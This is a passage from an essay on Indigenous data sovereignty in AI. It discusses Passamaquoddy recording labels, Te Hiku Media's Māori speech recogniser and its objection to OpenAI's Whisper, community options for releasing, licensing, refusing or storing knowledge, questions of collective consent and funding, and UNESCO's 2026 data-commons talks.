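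Most of this came from better sound and the elders' knowledge, and a label alone could not have achieved it. A label also can't stop anyone from copying a file, as Anderson admits. The Library of Congress' *Passamaquoddy description of the Snake song and dance*, the catalogue page for one cylinder, presents the labels as the tribe's request and leaves users to work out the law. The page also has a song transcription that elders supplied in 2019. A crawler could copy the transcription, and a company could sell a chatbot trained on it. The company would be ignoring the "this is not sold" label, but the label alone would give the tribe no grounds to sue.

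But a developer who wanted to respect the labels could write a pretraining filter that drops any page carrying the non-commercial label, which would be much easier than guessing what each community wants. Communities can also use labels to invite use of their data. Kukutai describes a related set of ten labels for biological and genetic data, including one for communities open to commercial proposals.

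Tribes may have stronger legal claims to some other recordings than Anderson's account suggests. Harbeson, in *Restitution of Tribal Voices*, argues that the Music Modernization Act, an American law of 2018, changed who owns sound recordings made before 1972. Harbeson thinks a tribe's own law would decide who owns those made on land that the tribe owned. That could let a tribe control recordings that outsiders published without its consent. It might not help the Passamaquoddy, because Fewkes recorded them in Calais, which is on their traditional territory but outside the two reservations to which settlers had confined them. Other tribes may struggle to show where a recording was made. AIPI (2019), a policy institute at Arizona State University, notes that early researchers often did not write down the location, the date or the performers' names.

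### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Unlike the Passamaquoddy, who had to recover recordings that somebody else had made, Te Hiku Media made its own. It belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand and has broadcast in Māori for more than 30 years, keeping what it recorded. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that started its move into digital work. Transcribing the archive was so slow that staff decided to teach a computer to do it, and in 2018 they got money from a public fund.

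The archive was not enough, so Te Hiku asked people for more. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the chip maker Nvidia's blog, that 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, or about seven minutes each. Te Hiku attributes this kind of response to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station.

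*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, by Leoni, Steven and colleagues at Te Hiku (2024), reports that the model's word error rate then fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the team increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and changed the model's design. (Lee gives a similar figure, 92 per cent accuracy.) Te Hiku measured this on its own test sentences, so the result can't be compared with another company's result on different ones. At one stage the team added 930 hours of English to the training data because many people mix English and Māori.

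That addition may have caused a failure. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* (listen) as "hakarongo" but spell it the usual way. Earlier models had handled this. A new model had a lower average error rate, but it turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. The language specialists refused to release it. The team added about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and over 500 hours of synthetic examples of people switching languages, and the problem went away. A company looking only at the average would probably have released the model, and it would have worked worst for the people whose tribes own Te Hiku.

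Te Hiku considers itself the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership. Outside developers can use the speech tools through an online service after signing a legally binding agreement. According to Kukutai's summary, the agreement forbids using the service for surveillance or tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, or any other purpose that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Without the rule on collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the service and train a competing speech tool on the transcripts.

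### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is 0.2 per cent of the total but more than three times what Te Hiku had started with. The true number may be lower, because software often mislabels small languages.

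Four of Te Hiku's staff criticised OpenAI's release of Whisper in a blog post (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*). The programmer Willison (2023) quoted the post's main questions: where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to them, and who gave the right to build something from them and release it openly. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

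Whisper offered Māori speakers a free tool that anyone could run on their own computer. But anyone could also use it for the surveillance that Te Hiku's terms forbid, and OpenAI could not prevent this after the release. The charge of colonisation is also stronger here than the charge of data colonialism against the running app, because New Zealand governments suppressed the Māori language for decades, and there was Māori audio on the web largely because Māori had fought to keep the language in use. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. In his view, Māori should be the ones to decide whether Apple's voice assistant, Siri, learns their language.

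In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori and retrain the models without their language. Another user replied that the model in question was an English-only version. To remove Māori from the multilingual version, OpenAI would have to train it again on the other 99.8 per cent of the audio, and it could not recall the copies already downloaded. Researchers are working on ways to make a trained model "unlearn" part of its data without starting over, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

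### Releasing, licensing, refusing or keeping a store

If a community withholds its knowledge, models will lack it, but the community can't reliably get that knowledge back after handing it over for training. Suppose the speakers' association holds 500 hours of everyday talk, the old woman's account of burning the hillsides, and the families' recipes for medicines. The association has four options for each.

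| Option | What the association can enforce | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | At most, conditions such as credit, if it owns the copyright | Any use by people who ignore the conditions, or copying after it changes its mind |
| Restricted licence | The terms, against whoever signed them; it can also cut off an online service | Use by people who never signed, or breaches it doesn't discover |
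| Refusal | Silence about what nobody has recorded | Outsiders' versions of the same knowledge |
| Searchable store | Who can read each item, and deletion from later answers | Copying by people who were allowed to read it |

*Open release* puts the language into the most products for the least money. It might suit the everyday talk, if the people recorded agree, because that talk contains few secrets and a model needs a lot of it.

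A licence works best when the licensor keeps control of the licensed material. Te Hiku can stop a developer's access because its model runs as an online service. If it sent out the recordings, it would have to detect any misuse and then pay lawyers to enforce the licence, perhaps in California. Other companies' terms can also undermine a licence. Te Hiku pointed out in a 2022 article that people who upload material to Google's services give Google the right to create derivative works from it. An association that kept its archive on such a service could set strict terms for everyone else but would already have granted Google that right.

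*Refusal* is the only sure protection for the third verse of the burning song, provided that nobody records it. But it gives a small people little bargaining power. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Jones told a business forum in 2025 that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data". This was hardly true of Whisper, since OpenAI could have left out Māori and lost only 0.2 per cent of its audio. Te Hiku also warns that a community that withholds its knowledge from outsiders may end up keeping it from its own members. Some 84 per cent of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the far north, so they depend on remote access.

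A *searchable store* keeps the knowledge out of the model's weights (its internal numbers). It uses the kind of look-up that would let a chatbot quote the old woman's account, but adds access rules. When a villager asks about a medicine, a program first checks who she is, then searches only the items she may read. If her family withdraws the recipe the next day, the next answer won't include it. The check has to come before the search because giving the model every recipe and instructing it not to reveal some of them would be much less safe. Users are good at getting models to ignore such instructions.

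Māori groups already run data stores of this kind, though not necessarily with a chatbot. Kukutai describes an app from the company Āhau that families use to record their genealogies in encrypted databases. The families manage the databases themselves, and the company keeps no copy. Te Whata, a platform for tribal statistics, has a closed section where tribes add their own information. The tribes' information managers must apply for access under the *Terms of use* of Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that runs the platform.

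The store also has weaknesses. Whoever runs the model can see the passages it receives, so if an outside company runs it, the company's terms must forbid keeping the passages or training on them. A reader can always copy an answer into an email. And a model that barely knows the language will understand little of a passage written in it, so the store can supply facts but won't make the model fluent. The association could therefore license the everyday talk for training, so that some model learns the language, and keep the material on medicines and burning in the store, where each family can still change its mind about sharing it.

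### Who speaks for a community

All four options assume that the association has a right to choose. Te Hiku has a better claim to that right than most, since five tribes own it, a meeting of elders was behind its digital work, and Jones chairs the assembly of one of the five tribes. Jones says that Māori should decide about Siri, but Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population and belong to many tribes besides these five, so it is not obvious who would decide. Even a tribe may be too large a unit. The research programme Tikanga in Technology examined data privacy from the point of view of Ngāti Tiipa, one of 33 tribes and smaller kin groups in the Waikato confederation. The Passamaquoddy live on both sides of the Canadian border, and Davis learned her song from a sister on the Canadian side.

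Individual ownership doesn't settle who has authority over the data either. The Spinoff quotes a speaker, Shedlock, who calls the idea that one person can own data "a very Pākehā one" (European), because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe at once. Yet the same article reports that Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of what they gave. The two claims are compatible if a person has the final say over her own voice but not over the family history she recites. She could then withdraw a recording by herself, but would need her relatives' agreement to publish it.

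How many relatives is a harder question. Suppose eight families share the recipe for the bark tea, and a company asks each of them separately. If any family can release it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

so the recipe will probably get out although every family was very likely to refuse. If all eight must agree, and each has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes, the chance of agreement is 0.9⁸, or only 43 per cent, and one stubborn family can block what nearly everybody wants. (Real families talk to each other, so the numbers would be less extreme.) A majority vote avoids both problems, but a family that loses the vote can't take its knowledge back.

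Because a release is permanent and a refusal usually isn't, it seems reasonable to require more than a bare majority for release. Delay is also risky, since the old woman may die before the families decide. They can reduce that risk by recording her now, putting the recording in the closed store, and deciding at a later meeting whether to train a model on it. Someone who thinks the knowledge should never leave the hillside will object even to the recording, and if that person is the old woman herself, her objection should be decisive.

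Leaders could also use collective rights against their own people. Kukutai and Taylor's definition covers data *about* a people, which, read literally, includes a newspaper report on a corrupt chief or a survey of violence against women. If the association could suppress those, data sovereignty would protect the powerful in the market town at the villagers' expense. A community has a much stronger claim to control what people shared in confidence, such as the medicines, than to control facts that outsiders or dissenting members found out for themselves. It can have a say in how researchers survey violence against women without being able to veto the results.

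### Who pays

Communities need money to control their data. Te Hiku's speech team consisted of a handful of engineers and language specialists, most of them Indigenous, and even that small team depended partly on the state. In the United States, a Ford Foundation grant of $118,000 helped staff return recordings to about 100 tribal communities in the 1980s, or about $1,180 for each community. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Who Owns an Ancestral Photo, Song, or Language?* (2019) mentions the endowment's second public grant to Anderson and Christen's work.

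A data store needs someone to run it for decades, but grants end. Selling licences would bring in money, but most buyers would be the companies whose use of the data worries people. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American specialist in AI ethics, suggested to Context that communities could form a data cooperative, which would pay them for their data and speed up research. Many small peoples could share the cost of lawyers and servers through a cooperative, and companies would find it harder to pit them against each other in negotiations. The cooperative would also have to decide whose refusal counts, which would be no easier among twenty peoples than among eight families.

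### Law and UNESCO's data commons

Binding law gives communities only partial authority over their data. According to Running Wolf, federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, and companies have no legal duty to pay the tribes or give them access to the data collected. A crawler running in a distant data centre is therefore outside tribal authority. New Zealand had no law on Māori data sovereignty when Kukutai wrote in 2024, and its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy. Kukutai concluded that the best defence against misuse might be Māori communities themselves.

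UN bodies have mostly issued recommendations. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* lists a 2024 General Assembly resolution on human rights in AI and a 2025 call from the UN's forum on Indigenous issues for meaningful inclusion in how AI is developed and governed. Our speakers could not rely on either in court.

The most recent effort concerns data commons, arrangements in which a community sets the conditions for access to a shared pool of its data. UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research group, discussed them with Indigenous leaders and others in New York on 22 September 2026, and UNESCO published the non-binding conclusions on 21 October under the title *Turning global interest into support for Indigenous-led AI*. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), participants wanted Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the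 earliest stages of design, and UNESCO stressed that Indigenous-led projects need lasting support in money, skills and relationships.

The GovLab had already presented data commons as a "middle path" after an August webinar with three Indigenous experts. A commons would have to use licences, a store or both, so it could enforce only what those can enforce. But it would save a community from having to draft every term and build every system from scratch. The three organisations have also started an incubator, announced in The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, which will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. AIthropology Lab is uneasy that a technology company helped to convene talks about the terms on which companies may use such data. Microsoft's involvement could still be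 useful if the company signed a community's terms for its own models and accepted any refusal.
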